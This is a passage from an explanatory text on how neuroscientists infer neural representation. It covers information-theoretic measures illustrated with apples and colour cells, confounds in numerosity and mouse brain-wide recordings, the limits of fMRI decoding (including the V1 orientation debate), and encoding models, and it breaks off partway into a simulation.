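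Sensitivity is also a poor guide to where in the brain a feature is represented. Mutual information with the feature cannot increase along a causal chain. Any information about a visible face that reaches the face area was already present in retinal activity, so the retina must be at least as sensitive to faces as the face area is. According to Pohl and colleagues, specificity to complex features tends to increase along the visual pathway, as does invariance to simpler ones such as an object's orientation.

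### A cell that responds to colour

Pohl and colleagues illustrate the measures with a researcher looking for a representation of ripeness. The researcher shows someone apples, records a neural response to each apple and notes whether the person chooses to eat it. In this species, red apples tend to be ripe. Suppose there are 100 apples, of which 40 are ripe and red, 10 ripe and green, 10 unripe and red, and 40 unripe and green. One cell fires for every red apple and no green ones.

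Half the apples are ripe, so H(s) is 1 bit. The cell fires for 50 apples, 40 of them ripe, and stays silent for 50, 40 of them unripe. Someone who guesses "ripe" whenever the cell fires and "unripe" whenever it doesn't will be right 80 times out of 100. The uncertainty left after seeing the response is

H(s|r) = −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits

The mutual information is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits, and sensitivity is 0.28 / 1 = 0.28. The cell fires for half the apples, so H(r) is also 1 bit and specificity is also 0.28. Researchers often estimate sensitivity by a decoder's accuracy. The accuracy here is 80 per cent, which sounds much better than 0.28, but guessing at random would score 50 per cent.

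Once colour is known, the cell's response adds no information about ripeness, because the cell fires for every red apple and for no green one. The uncertainty about ripeness given colour, H(s|n), is 0.72 bits, and it stays at 0.72 bits when the response is also known. So I(s;r|n) is 0, and conditional sensitivity is 0 / 0.72 = 0.

To measure invariance, we hold ripeness fixed instead. The cell fires for 40 of the 50 ripe apples and 10 of the 50 unripe ones, so H(r|s) is 0.72 bits. Knowing the colour as well removes all of that uncertainty, so I(n;r|s) is also 0.72 bits. Invariance to colour is therefore 1 − 0.72 / 0.72 = 0.

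These results depend on the apples as well as on the cell. The same cell gives quite different numbers with other sets of 100:

| Apples (ripe red, ripe green, unripe red, unripe green) | Decoding accuracy | Sensitivity to ripeness | Conditional sensitivity given colour | Invariance to colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 0, 0, 50 | 100% | 1 | undefined (0/0) | undefined (0/0) |
| 40, 10, 10, 40 | 80% | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |
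| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the apples in the top row, the cell looks like a perfect detector of ripeness, and the two measures that would reveal the mistake can't be calculated. Later analysis can't fix this, so the researcher has to find some ripe green apples or unripe red ones before recording.

Noise in real neurons can inflate the invariance score. Suppose the cell fires for 60 per cent of red apples and 40 per cent of green ones. It still responds only to colour, yet in the 40, 10, 10, 40 set its invariance to colour is 0.98. This is because nearly all its variability is noise, which the denominator, H(r|s), includes. A cell that fired entirely at random would score a perfect 1. Conditional sensitivity is still 0 for the noisy colour cell, so it is the safer check here. Pohl and colleagues mention a study that measured specificity by dividing by the information a response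 carries about the whole stimulus, which excludes noise. The same change to the invariance formula would lower the score from 0.98 to about 0.36.

Pohl's group treats the colour cell as representing colour, which a careless researcher mistakes for ripeness. On Millikan's approach, however, the cell may represent ripeness if it triggers eating and red apples nourished the animal's ancestors because they were usually ripe, much as the frog's detector may represent insects. Pohl and colleagues say their framework is not designed to settle what a representation is.

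### Choosing stimuli and recordings

Researchers cannot vary every feature, so they have to choose those that correlate with the feature of interest and could plausibly drive the response, such as colour in a study of apples. They can also vary the task or the sense through which a stimulus arrives. A response that indicates an event's location whether the event is seen or heard is strong evidence that the response represents location. A response that indicates location only when the task requires it is harder to interpret, because the brain may represent some things only when it needs them.

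Experimenters also choose between natural and controlled stimuli. Features occur together in nature, and controlled stimuli are designed to separate them. But controlled stimuli can mislead about how well a neuron does its normal work. Pohl and colleagues cite recordings from 1995 in which the spikes of auditory neurons were more specific to sounds with a natural distribution than to sounds without one. A thorough study would report results for both kinds of stimuli, because controlled stimuli are better for working out which feature drives the response, while results from natural stimuli matter more for a theory that ties content to what a state indicated in the animal's normal surroundings.

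Researchers also have to avoid assuming a straight-line relation, because correlation alone can make a cell seem unrelated to a feature that its firing varies with. For example, a cell might fire for underripe and rotten apples but not for ripe ones. If the three kinds are equally common and evenly spaced on a scale of ripeness, the correlation between ripeness and firing is zero, because the rise at one end cancels the rise at the other. Yet the mutual information is 0.92 bits out of a possible 1.58, so sensitivity is 0.58.

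Testing features one at a time can also hide a relation. Suppose that, in the evenly mixed set of apples, a cell fires only for ripe green apples and unripe red ones. Its sensitivity to ripeness and its sensitivity to colour are both 0. But if the colour is known, the cell's firing shows exactly whether the apple is ripe, so its conditional sensitivity is 1. Pohl and colleagues conclude that such a cell represents the combination of colour and ripeness, which in this case would be whether the apple's colour is misleading.

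Researchers can reach opposite conclusions about invariance depending on whether they analyse single cells or populations. In V1, the first area of the cortex to receive visual input, a neuron's firing depends on the contrast of a striped image as well as its orientation. A moderate firing rate might mean faint stripes at the cell's preferred orientation or high-contrast stripes at another angle. But researchers have decoded orientation from groups of V1 neurons regardless of contrast, because changes in contrast and orientation affect the group's pattern of activity differently. Population analyses need far more data, though. A hundred cells that are each either firing or silent have 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns of activity, and no experiment can estimate the probability of each. Researchers have to group the patterns coarsely or fit a simplified model, and either can bias the result.

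### Number, density and area

The number of items in a display, or numerosity, is a real feature with much worse confounds than ripeness. Number equals density multiplied by the area over which the items are spread. In the logarithmic form used in *Psychophysical evidence for the number sense*, log number is log density plus log area. Number also equals the total surface of the items divided by their average size. When number varies, holding one of these quantities constant forces another to change. For instance, dots must get smaller as their number increases if their total surface is to stay constant. In one standard set of displays with constant total surface, described in *Data describing the accuracy of non-numerical visual features in predicting fMRI responses*, the correlation between the area of each dot and the logarithm of number is −0.89.

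Conditioning on everything at once doesn't solve the problem. The density and area of a display together determine the number of items exactly, so H(s|n) is 0 and conditional sensitivity is undefined, as it was for the perfectly correlated apples. Unlike with the apples, the experimenter can't fix this by choosing different stimuli, because the relation is arithmetical.

Castaldi, Piazza and colleagues (2019), in *Attentional amplification of neural codes for number independent of other quantities*, tried to separate number from other quantities as far as is mathematically possible. They scanned 20 adults who looked at 6, 10 or 17 dots, in three average sizes, spread over a large or a small area. Number, dot size and area varied independently, though number still correlated somewhat with density and total surface. Participants had to remember the number of dots in some blocks and their average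 size in others, and were about equally accurate on both tasks (86 and 85 per cent correct).

A decoder could distinguish the numbers in every region tested, from V1 up to the intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the parietal cortex long associated with number. But like the 80 per cent decoder of ripeness, it might have used other features, in this case density or surface. Castaldi and colleagues therefore measured how different the activity was for each pair of displays, and used regression to estimate how much number, dot size, area, total surface and density each contributed to those differences. Number made its own contribution in every region. Its contribution was larger when participants were attending to number, especially beyond the early visual areas, while the other four contributions did not change significantly.

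The regression is possible because it uses the size of the difference between two displays and ignores its direction. If one display has twice the density of another and their areas also differ by a factor of two, their numbers of dots may differ by a factor of four or not at all. So Castaldi's team tested whether patterns of activity are spaced in the way that numbers are spaced. This is narrower than claiming that the activity carries information about number that density and area together lack. No activity could do that, because density and area together determine number. The team's results also show that failing to detect an effect does not mean the brain lacks the information. Average dot size had no detectable effect in any region, even though the participants judged it well and so must have had the information somewhere in their brains.

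*Numerosity tuning in human association cortices and local image contrast representations* (Paul, van Ackooij and colleagues, 2022) tested a confound that was not among those five quantities, aggregate Fourier power. Neurons in the early visual areas respond to contrast at particular orientations and levels of detail, from coarse to fine, and aggregate Fourier power is the sum of a display's contrast over all of these. It rises with the number of dots, roughly as number to the power 0.47, almost regardless of their size, spacing or shape. In the fMRI data, Fourier power predicted activity in V1 and neighbouring areas better than number did. Number was the better predictor in later areas, where small patches of cortex each respond most to a particular number.

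These differences were consistent but very small. The better model explained about half a percentage point more of the variance in the early areas and one percentage point more in the later ones, perhaps because the two features are so hard to tell apart. Still, Fourier power may well account for the contribution of number that Castaldi and colleagues found in V1. The evidence for number is stronger in the parietal cortex, but still not conclusive. Pohl and colleagues cite a study in which the number that evoked the strongest response in a patch of cortex changed with the size of the dots, so the tuning was not invariant. They suggest that parietal neurons may represent a mixture of quantities until a task requires number specifically. The effect of attention in Castaldi's experiment is consistent with that suggestion.

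### Choice and movement across the mouse brain

Even after researchers remove confounds, neural activity in many parts of the brain still varies with some features. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (International Brain Laboratory, 2025) combined recordings from 139 mice in 12 laboratories, all trained on the same task. A striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre and earn a drop of water. The main analyses covered 62,857 neurons in 201 regions.

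In many regions, including parts of the hindbrain and cerebellum, the researchers could decode the mouse's choice from activity in the last tenth of a second before the wheel moved. They could decode the wheel's speed from 163 of the 201 regions. In nearly all regions, they could also decode whether the mouse had just chosen correctly. In most regions, more than half the neurons correlated with at least one movement of the nose, paw, pupil or tongue.

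Some of this is the apple problem again, because the mice chose correctly on 81 per cent of trials, so the side of the patch and the choice went together about as often as redness and ripeness did among the 100 apples. The decoders did not correct for this, but a separate test of single neurons did, by comparing only trials that differed in one variable while the others stayed the same. In that test, 4 per cent of neurons varied with choice and 0.5 per cent with the side of the patch. The test misses weak signals spread over many cells, so the true figures may be higher. The neurons that varied with choice were still scattered widely, with the largest proportions in the hindbrain, cerebellum, midbrain and thalamus.

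The wheel-speed result needed a different control because wheel speed rises and falls in much the same way on each trial, so a decoder can do fairly well by learning the usual pattern. To correct for this, the International Brain Laboratory also tried to decode wheel movements taken from other sessions, including sessions with other mice, and subtracted that performance from the performance on the session's own movements. The count of 163 regions is based on the corrected results. The signals after a correct choice were also ambiguous, because mice lick when they receive water. Activity across the brain oscillated about ten times a second in step with the licking, and the researchers think movement accounts for more of this activity than reward does.

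Earlier studies had found movement signals outside the brain areas that textbooks associate with movement. *Spontaneous behaviors drive multidimensional, brainwide activity* described an ongoing signal in recordings of more than 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice. The signal was partly related to what the animal was doing, and it also appeared across the forebrain. Musall, Kaufman and colleagues (2019), in *Single-trial neural dynamics are dominated by richly varied movements*, reported that movements dominated activity across the cortex even in animals performing a task they knew well. *A Standardized Nonvisual Behavioral Event Is Broadcasted Homogeneously across Cortical Visual Areas* reported that 47 per cent of neurons in the mouse visual cortex were active when the animals fidgeted. In flies, *The spatial and temporal structure of neural activity across the fly brain* found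 that the activity of most neurons correlated with running and flailing.

Spontaneous movements may affect activity in the visual cortex less in monkeys. In *Activity in primate visual cortex is minimally driven by spontaneous movements*, Talluri, Kang and colleagues (2023) found very little of this effect in macaques. In any species, an animal that moves may also move its eyes, which changes the image on the retina. Researchers therefore have to rule out an ordinary visual response before calling a signal in the visual cortex a movement signal.

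Neural activity related to small movements can also be mistaken for activity related to a decision, because a neuron that responds to a movement will covary with the choice if the movement does. Wang, Kurgyis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-wide analysis reveals movement encoding structured across and within brain areas*, analysed recordings of more than 50,000 neurons in mice that heard a tone, waited 1.2 seconds and then licked left or right. A classifier given only video of the mice could often predict the choice before the lick. Its score averaged 0.51 before the tone and 0.66 between the tone and the lick, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The movements that predicted the choice, such as a twitch of the jaw or a swing of the paw, differed between mice.

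To separate choice signals from movement signals, Wang and colleagues used trials on which the video of the mouse's movements suggested one choice but the mouse made the other. On these trials, some neurons followed the choice and others followed the movement. Neurons that followed the choice outnumbered those that followed the movement by 4.8 to 1 in a part of the motor cortex that is critical for directional licking, but by only 1.2 to 1 in the medulla, at the base of the brain. Movement therefore does not fully explain choice signals. But this control depends on how completely the movements are recorded. A neural network working from the raw video explained 330 per cent more of the variance in neural activity than tracking the nose, tongue and jaw did, so correcting for those three alone would leave a lot of movement-related activity in the data. The cameras also missed the hind legs.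 The International Brain Laboratory ended its choice analysis at the first movement of the wheel, which would not exclude earlier twitches.

When a signal is this widespread, finding it in a particular region is weak evidence that the region represents the feature. Suppose that 20 of the 201 regions represent the speed of the wheel, and that all 20 are among the 163 from which a decoder can recover it. A region picked at random has about a 10 per cent chance of being one of the 20, and a successful decoding raises that chance only to 20 in 163, or about 12 per cent. A failed decoding would be more informative, but only if the recording was good enough to pick up the signal. The International Brain Laboratory warns against drawing strong conclusions from its own negative results.

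Far more than 20 regions may represent movement, since an area that interprets touch or vision has good reason to take the body's movements into account. The recordings fit that view, but they also fit the possibility that some signals reach areas that have no need of them. Wang and colleagues point out that brain areas are so densely connected that filtering out every irrelevant signal might be too demanding.

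Differences in strength and timing help a little. Timing, for example, can help distinguish feedback from commands when a correlation with movement alone would not. In Wang's data, activity in the somatosensory cortex, which receives signals from the body, best matched movements about 13 milliseconds earlier, as feedback would. Activity in the licking area best matched movements about 9 milliseconds later, as a command would.

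Better measurement of covariation cannot show whether an area's activity plays a part in behaviour. Pohl and colleagues describe an area that receives spillover activity from a genuine representation of ripeness but plays no part in the decision to eat. If the spillover were an exact copy, the two areas would have identical sensitivity, specificity and invariance, and every decoder would do equally well on both. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to stimulate or silence each one and see whether the person's choice of apples changed. Experimenters have done this with several regions that carry decision signals, and the International Brain Laboratory notes that silencing them sometimes has little effect on the animal's behaviour.

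## Decoding stimuli from brain activity

If a decoder can recover a mouse's choice from activity in its midbrain, or the number of dots in a display from activity in a person's parietal cortex, then the activity varies with that feature. Neuroscientists often go further and conclude that the region represents the feature. They mostly draw this conclusion from fMRI data using multivariate pattern analysis (MVPA), a family of methods that look for differences in the pattern of activity across many voxels.

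### The steps of a decoding study

*Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) explains the method with an imaginary experiment. Someone lies in a scanner and looks at two gratings, patches of parallel stripes tilted at different angles. The researchers want to know whether activity in V1 distinguishes the two gratings.

Researchers show each of two gratings many times over several scanning runs and record every voxel's response. They then select a region, using anatomy or a separate scan that locates the voxels responding to the part of the screen where the gratings appear. If the region has 200 voxels, each presentation gives a list of 200 numbers, x₁ to x₂₀₀. The selection must not depend on the data that will later test the decoder, because anyone who searches thousands of voxels for the 200 that best separate the gratings will find some that separate them by luck.

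Next, the researchers train a classifier, a decoder that assigns each pattern to a category. Most studies use a linear classifier, which multiplies each voxel's response by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀₀x₂₀₀

The classifier labels a pattern "left-tilted" if its score is above a threshold and "right-tilted" otherwise. Training finds the weights and threshold that work best on the training data. With 200 weights and only 100 presentations, some set of weights will almost always label every training pattern correctly, even if the responses are pure noise. High accuracy on the training data is therefore not evidence that the responses carry information about the tilt, so the researchers hold back one run, train on the others, and test on the one they held back. They repeat this until every run has served as the test, then average the results.

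Finally, they compare the accuracy with chance, which is 50 per cent for two equally common gratings. The fewer the trials, the further above chance the accuracy has to be. Someone guessing at random on 100 independent trials will get 59 or more right less than 5 per cent of the time, but with 20 trials the same threshold is 15 right, or 75 per cent. Because the rounds of testing share training data, they aren't fully independent, so many researchers shuffle the labels and repeat the analysis thousands of times, counting how often the shuffled data give an accuracy at least as high as the real data.

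Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, point out that when a classifier is tested on fresh data, wrong assumptions about the noise lower its accuracy. Such mistakes therefore make researchers more likely to miss information than to report information that isn't there. They also warn that a map of the classifier's weights may not show where the information is. Suppose voxel 1 responds to the tilt but is noisy, and voxel 2 contains only the same noise. The best classifier subtracts voxel 2 from voxel 1 to cancel the noise, so voxel 2 has a large weight although it carries no information about the tilt by itself.

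### What a pattern can show that an average hides

Before multivoxel pattern analysis (MVPA), researchers usually compared a region's average response to different stimuli. Suppose chairs raise one voxel's activity by 1 per cent and lower its neighbour's by 1 per cent, and shoes do the reverse. The average across the two voxels is the same for chairs and shoes, but anyone who looks at each voxel separately can tell which object the person saw.

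Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues (2001), in *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex*, showed that the category of object a person is looking at can be identified from patterns of activity in the part of the brain that includes the face area. They scanned six people looking at faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and scrambled pictures. Without training a classifier, they split each person's data into odd and even runs and checked whether, for example, the pattern for chairs in the even runs correlated better with the odd-run pattern for chairs than with the one for shoes. The patterns identified the right category in 96 per cent of such comparisons, where chance is 50 per cent.

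Haxby's team tested whether this result came only from regions that respond strongly to one category, such as the face area. For each pair of categories, they removed every voxel that responded most to either of them, and accuracy fell only to 94 per cent. When they used only the voxels that responded most to faces, they were still right 83 per cent of the time, with better than chance results for every category except shoes. They concluded that the face area is part of a more extended representation of all objects and is not dedicated to faces.

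Kanwisher and her colleagues had compared only how strongly the face area responded to different pictures, so these results were new evidence about that area. But the conclusion goes beyond the evidence. A population of neurons that served only to detect faces would probably respond a little more to some objects than to others, because some objects look more like faces. A decoder could use those differences to distinguish a bottle from a house even if no other part of the brain used them.

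Haxby and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. In data from an earlier experiment, they used responses to photographs of faces, houses and chairs to identify the category of line drawings, and vice versa. They were right 96 per cent of the time, even when they excluded the most responsive voxels, so the patterns did not depend on brightness or contrast peculiar to photographs.

### The decoder's dictum

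Ritchie and colleagues use the term "decoder's dictum" for the claim that if researchers can decode information from patterns of neural activity, they have strong evidence about what those patterns represent. Other scientists rarely explain why this should be so, and Ritchie and colleagues reconstruct the argument.

The argument from decoding to representation begins with the fact that successful decoding shows that the activity carries information about the stimulus. The next premise is that the brain represents things in population codes, which are patterns of activity spread over many neurons. A later area can use such a code only if the information can be recovered from the pattern. The argument then adds a theory of content close to Dretske's, on which a state represents what it carries information about, provided that the information is in a format the rest of the system can use.

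Linear classifiers are supposed to link what a researcher can decode from brain activity to what the brain itself can decode. On a simple model, a neuron adds up its inputs, each weighted by the strength of its connection, and fires if the total is high enough. A linear classifier computes the same weighted sum. If it can recover the orientation of a grating, then a neuron receiving the same inputs could too, so the information must be in a format the brain can use.

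This step explains why nobody credits the retina with representing faces. The information is there, but a single weighted sum can't extract it. The step also explains why researchers distrust more flexible, nonlinear classifiers. A program can recognise faces from a photograph's pixels, and could presumably do so from a complete recording of the retina, but its success would come from its own processing.

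Ritchie and colleagues think the argument fails at this step. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum, which a neuron could also do, but training uses the experimenter's labels to set the weights and exploits any difference between the conditions, whether or not the brain uses that difference. They call such classifiers "informationally greedy". If people blinked slightly more at one grating than at the other, a classifier could learn to detect the blinks.

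De Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016) similarly argue in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* that successful decoding shows that an experimenter can receive the information in the measured activity, but not that the rest of the cortex can.

### What decoders pick up in V1

Orientation in V1 should be an easy case for the dictum, because neurons there are known to respond most to edges at particular angles. In 2005 Kamitani and Tong reported decoding the orientation of a grating from human V1 with ordinary fMRI, and many others have done so since.

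It is surprising that orientation can be decoded from fMRI voxels. Neurons that prefer the same orientation cluster in columns less than a millimetre wide, and the full range of orientations repeats about every two millimetres. Kamitani and Tong's voxels were three millimetres across, so each should have contained columns for every orientation and responded about equally to all of them. Since decoding worked, the voxels must have had slight preferences, and researchers have argued for two decades about their source.

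The explanation that made the result famous is that voxels sample orientation columns unevenly. Because the columns are irregular, one voxel may contain slightly more neurons that prefer vertical stripes, and another slightly more that prefer horizontal ones. A classifier can combine many of these small imbalances to guess the orientation reliably. If this explanation is right, fMRI can pick up structures smaller than a voxel, and the decoder draws indirectly on activity in the columns that physiologists would identify as the representation of orientation.

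Freeman, Brouwer and colleagues (2011), in *Orientation Decoding Depends on Maps, Not Columns*, proposed a much coarser source of the orientation signal. V1 is laid out as a map of the visual field, and they found that voxels tend to respond more strongly to stripes pointing towards the centre of gaze, which is called a radial bias. Vertical stripes therefore produce more activity in the parts of V1 representing the areas above and below the centre, and horizontal stripes in the parts representing the left and right. A decoder can tell the orientations apart using this broad difference alone.

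Freeman's team tested whether the coarse map was enough by averaging together voxels that responded to similar positions, which would blur any fine pattern. Decoding still worked. They then subtracted from each voxel's response the part that its position predicted. The remainder supported no more decoding than they would expect from an imperfect subtraction, so they concluded that decoding depended on the map.

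Pratte, Sy and colleagues (2016), in *Radial bias is not necessary for orientation decoding*, repeated the experiment and found a fault in that last comparison. Freeman's team had estimated the effect of imperfect subtraction from responses to rotating wedges, which they used to map position. The wedges also produced faster fluctuations that the subtraction didn't remove, so the benchmark was too high and could hide real information about orientation. When Pratte and colleagues slowed the rotation from 24 to 72 seconds a cycle, or softened the wedges' edges, they could still decode orientation after removing the radial bias.

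*Local opposite orientation preferences in V1* (Alink, Walther and colleagues, 2017) provides further evidence for a fine pattern. The team scanned 18 people with two-millimetre voxels. If the radial bias were the only source of information, all the voxels in a small patch of V1 should prefer the same orientation. Some might respond more weakly, but none should reliably prefer the opposite orientation. The team sorted the voxels by their preferences in one part of the data and tested them on another. They decoded the grating with 75 per cent accuracy from voxels that preferred the radial orientation, and 63 per cent from neighbouring voxels that preferred the opposite one. They also decoded the direction of spirals with 68 per cent accuracy. A radial bias could not distinguish the spirals, because the arms of both made the same angle with the radial direction everywhere.

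A third explanation is that the decoded signal comes from the edge of the picture. Experimenters usually show a grating through a round window. Vertical stripes cross the window's edge at the top but run parallel to it at the sides, so the image contains both vertical and horizontal orientations at the top and only vertical ones at the sides. Neurons that prefer different orientations all contribute to a voxel's signal, so the response may be stronger at the top. With horizontal stripes, the stronger responses are at the sides. A decoder can then infer the orientation from where the activity is strongest, even if no voxel prefers any orientation.

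Roth, Heeger and Merriam (2018), in *Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex*, simulated V1 and summed the output over all orientations, so the simulated voxels had no built-in orientation preference. The voxels still showed a radial bias when the gratings appeared in a round window. The team then scanned 13 people looking at gratings through a pattern of rings or a pattern of wedges. The edges of the wedges run at right angles to those of the rings. A decoder trained and tested with the same pattern did well. A decoder trained with one pattern and tested with the other did worse than chance, but its accuracy recovered almost completely when the researchers shifted the orientation labels by 90 degrees. It had learned how the gratings interacted with the edges, so changing the edges made it label vertical gratings as horizontal and vice versa.

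Heeger and Merriam had also worked on the 2011 study, which seemed to rule out this possibility. They had blurred the edge of the grating until it was invisible and found much the same map. The 2018 simulation shows that this control failed because any change in contrast, however gradual, has the effect. Blurring only spreads the change over a larger area.

The problem also arises with calcium imaging, which has much finer resolution than fMRI. Calcium imaging of a midbrain area had shown maps of orientation preference that changed with the stimulus. Kuo, Gardner and Merriam (2025), in *Shared computational principles for mouse superior colliculus and primate population orientation selectivity*, modelled this area and reproduced much of the data with simulated neurons that had round receptive fields and no built-in preference for any orientation.

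### Where the orientation dispute stands

None of the three explanations has eliminated the others. The edge effect is large, but Alink and colleagues argue that it should be the same for both of their spirals, and it doesn't explain why neighbouring voxels have opposite preferences. Shifting the voxel grid slightly between training and testing should disrupt a fine pattern, but the evidence on this conflicts. In an earlier experiment that the 2018 paper cites, moving the scanned slices by half a voxel made no difference to decoding. Alink's team shifted their images by a millimetre after the scan and found a significant drop in four of six comparisons, though this also blurs the images.

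A radial bias probably exists alongside the edge effect. Roth, Kay and Merriam (2022), in *Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1*, used scans of eight people who had each seen 9,000 to 10,000 photographs. They modelled each voxel's response from the content of the photographs, with and without information about orientation. Across all voxels, both models explained about 3 per cent of the variance. In the voxels with the clearest signals, the model with orientation predicted responses better, and the preferred orientations formed a radial map that edges could not explain. The researchers add that, because they did not use MVPA, their results do not directly settle what information decoders rely on.

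Smaller voxels have also not settled whether decoding relies on columns. Haenelt, Chaimow and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding of columnar-level organization across cortical depth using BOLD- and CBV-fMRI*, scanned five people with voxels of 0.8 millimetres and decoded which eye was receiving a stimulus. V1 also has columns for each eye, about a millimetre wide. If the decoder relied mainly on these columns, it should do best in the deeper layer where signals from the two eyes arrive, because the signals are most separate there. Instead, accuracy increased from the deep layers towards the surface and levelled off around the middle. Haenelt's team think the columns are unlikely to be the main source of the decoded signal, and suspect large veins that carry blood towards the surface. When they selected voxels using only the deepest data, accuracy peaked just below the middle, but they treat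 this result as tentative.

Decoders probably use both large-scale differences in activity and finer patterns. The large-scale differences probably account for most of the decoding of ordinary gratings, but nobody has reliably measured how much the finer patterns contribute. The mixture is likely to vary with voxel size, the stimulus and the blood vessels in the region.

This is a problem for the dictum, even though its conclusion that V1 represents orientation is true on most views. People can see that stripes are vertical whether they look at them through rings or wedges, so a decoder that depends on the window is not decoding V1's representation of orientation. Researchers who knew only the decoding results about V1 would have reached the right conclusion without good evidence for it.

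### When decoding disagrees with single cells

In other cases, decoding would lead researchers to the wrong conclusion. Most neurons in V5/MT+, an area towards the side of the visual cortex, respond to the direction of motion, but fewer than half of those in V1 are sensitive to motion. *Imaging the columnar functional organization of human area MT+ to axis-of-motion stimuli* reports strong evidence that the human area has columns for the axis along which things move. Yet in a 2009 fMRI study that Ritchie and colleagues describe, a classifier identified motion with 86 per cent accuracy from V1 and only 65 per cent from V5/MT+.

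Applying the dictum only to the region with the best decoding does not seem to save it, because here that would pick V1 over V5/MT+, the area specialised for motion. A later study found a large-scale bias for direction in V1 and its neighbours but not in V5/MT+, which would explain why decoding was better in V1. The 2009 experimenters drew no strong conclusion from the difference in decoding, because the two areas may be organised differently.

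Dubois and colleagues found the opposite mismatch in macaques in 2015. They compared fMRI decoding with recordings from single neurons in the face patches, a set of areas with many face-selective cells. Both methods revealed which way a face was turned. In the patches nearest the front of the brain, single neurons also carried strong information about whose face it was, but the fMRI decoder could not recover it. One likely reason is that neurons preferring different individuals are mixed together, so each voxel responds about equally to all of them.

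### What linear decoding can still show

Defenders of decoding can accept much of this. Kriegeskorte and Douglas say that a pattern represents something if it serves to convey information to later regions that use it to produce successful behaviour. They claim that if a linear decoder succeeds, a neuron connected to enough of the pattern could read out the information directly, but not that decoding alone shows that the pattern is a representation. Many neuroscientists call information that can be read out in this way "explicit".

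How much we can infer from successful decoding depends on the decoder's task. Kriegeskorte and Douglas give the example of one photograph of a cat and one of a dog. A linear decoder should be able to distinguish them from activity in the retina, V1 or any later visual area, because any two pictures differ. Adding more photographs doesn't help if researchers train and test the decoder on the same ones, since it can learn the peculiarities of each. If it learns from some cats and dogs and then correctly classifies different ones, the region must carry information about something the animals in each category share. Classifying new animals this way would be very hard using activity in the retina.

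Testing a decoder on new animals, or on line drawings after training it on photographs, is a good answer to part of the objection about greed, because the decoder can exploit far fewer accidental differences. The decoder in the experiment with rings and wedges failed a test of this kind. But even a decoder that passes shows only that the brain could use the information. It might also succeed by using a feature that members of a category share but that the researcher didn't have in mind, such as the shape of the ears.

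Ritchie and colleagues still accept decoding as one line of evidence among others, and they think it is more persuasive when the arrangement of the patterns also predicts how people judge or respond to the stimuli. Decoding can also answer some questions regardless of where the decoded signal comes from. For example, Kamitani and Tong decoded which of two overlapping orientations a person was attending to, which shows that attention changes activity in V1, whether the decoder relies on columns, maps or edges.

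### How to read a decoding result

These are the main things to check before accepting that a region represents what someone has decoded from it:

- Did the researchers choose the voxels and train the decoder without using the test data? Even a legitimate choice can affect the answer, as it did in Haenelt's study.
- What is chance, and how many people took part? An accuracy of 20 per cent is more than three times chance for 16 orientations and useless for two. Freeman's main experiment had three participants, all of them authors, so it says less about people in general than Alink's 18.
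- Does the region simply respond more in one condition? A decoder can succeed because of an overall difference in activity, which might reflect effort or attention. Ritchie and colleagues cite a simulation in which a decoder reliably detected such a difference although conventional averaging had missed it.
- What else differed between the conditions, including things the experimenters thought they had controlled?
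- Did the decoder have to generalise to new examples, or only to repeated measurements of the same ones?
- Was the decoder simple enough that its success depends on the format of the activity and not on its own computations?
- Is there independent evidence that the region carries this information and that later processes use it? Recordings from single neurons can help with the first. For the second, some researchers compare decoding on correct and incorrect trials, but interventions provide stronger evidence.

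How strongly a failure to decode suggests that a region lacks some information depends on how likely the decoder was to detect that information if it was present. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the region carries the information, and the decoder gives a false positive 5 per cent of the time when the information is absent. If the decoder detects the information 90 per cent of the time when it is present, a failure lowers the probability from 50 to about 10 per cent. If it detects the information only 20 per cent of the time, a failure lowers the probability only to about 46 per cent.

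Researchers can estimate this detection rate by checking whether the same decoder recovers another feature from the same region. But Dubois's decoder recovered the direction a face was pointing and still missed its identity, so the check is informative only if the brain lays out both features at a similar spatial scale. Researchers using fMRI alone often don't know whether it does.

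## Predicting brain activity from features and comparing similarity patterns

A decoder may succeed by using a feature the researcher didn't have in mind, so its success is weak evidence about how a brain region represents the information. To study that, researchers mostly use encoding models or representational similarity analysis. Encoding models work in the opposite direction to decoders, predicting brain activity from features. Representational similarity analysis measures how similar a region's responses to different stimuli are. Both methods can test a specific guess about which features matter, but both can also give good results when the guess is wrong.

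### Encoding models

In 2008 Mitchell and colleagues predicted fMRI patterns for nouns that they had left out when fitting their model. They described each noun by 25 numbers, which recorded how often it appears in a large body of text with verbs such as "eat", "taste", "run" and "fear". They then predicted each voxel's response as a weighted sum of those numbers:

predicted response = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₂₅f₂₅

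Here f₁ might be the noun's score for "eat", and w₁ how much that voxel's response rises with the score. Mitchell's team estimated the weights from one set of nouns and used them to predict the responses to others. An ordinary classifier trained to tell yellow objects from orange ones can't handle green ones because it has no label for them, whereas an encoding model can predict the response to green from a description of green in terms of the model's features.

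Researchers score an encoding model by how well its predictions match new measurements. Ideally they compare the score with the noise ceiling, the best score any model could achieve given the noise in the data. Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that, as with decoders, it matters how different the test stimuli are from the training stimuli. A model that accurately predicts responses to new photographs may still fail with photographs of a different kind.

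A good score shows that the features account for some of the variability in the response. Pohl and colleagues treat the score as a lower bound on specificity, since the response may depend on the features in ways that a weighted sum misses. Mitchell and colleagues went further, suggesting that the brain may represent concrete nouns by their sensory and motor features.

### Predicting a binary code from decimal digits

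A simulation shows why this stronger conclusion does not follow. The stimuli are the whole numbers from 0 to 99,999, and the features are their five decimal digits, so 3,497 is described as 0, 3, 4, 9, 7. The simulated brain region has 17 voxels, and each holds one binary digit of the number, so none holds a decimal digit.

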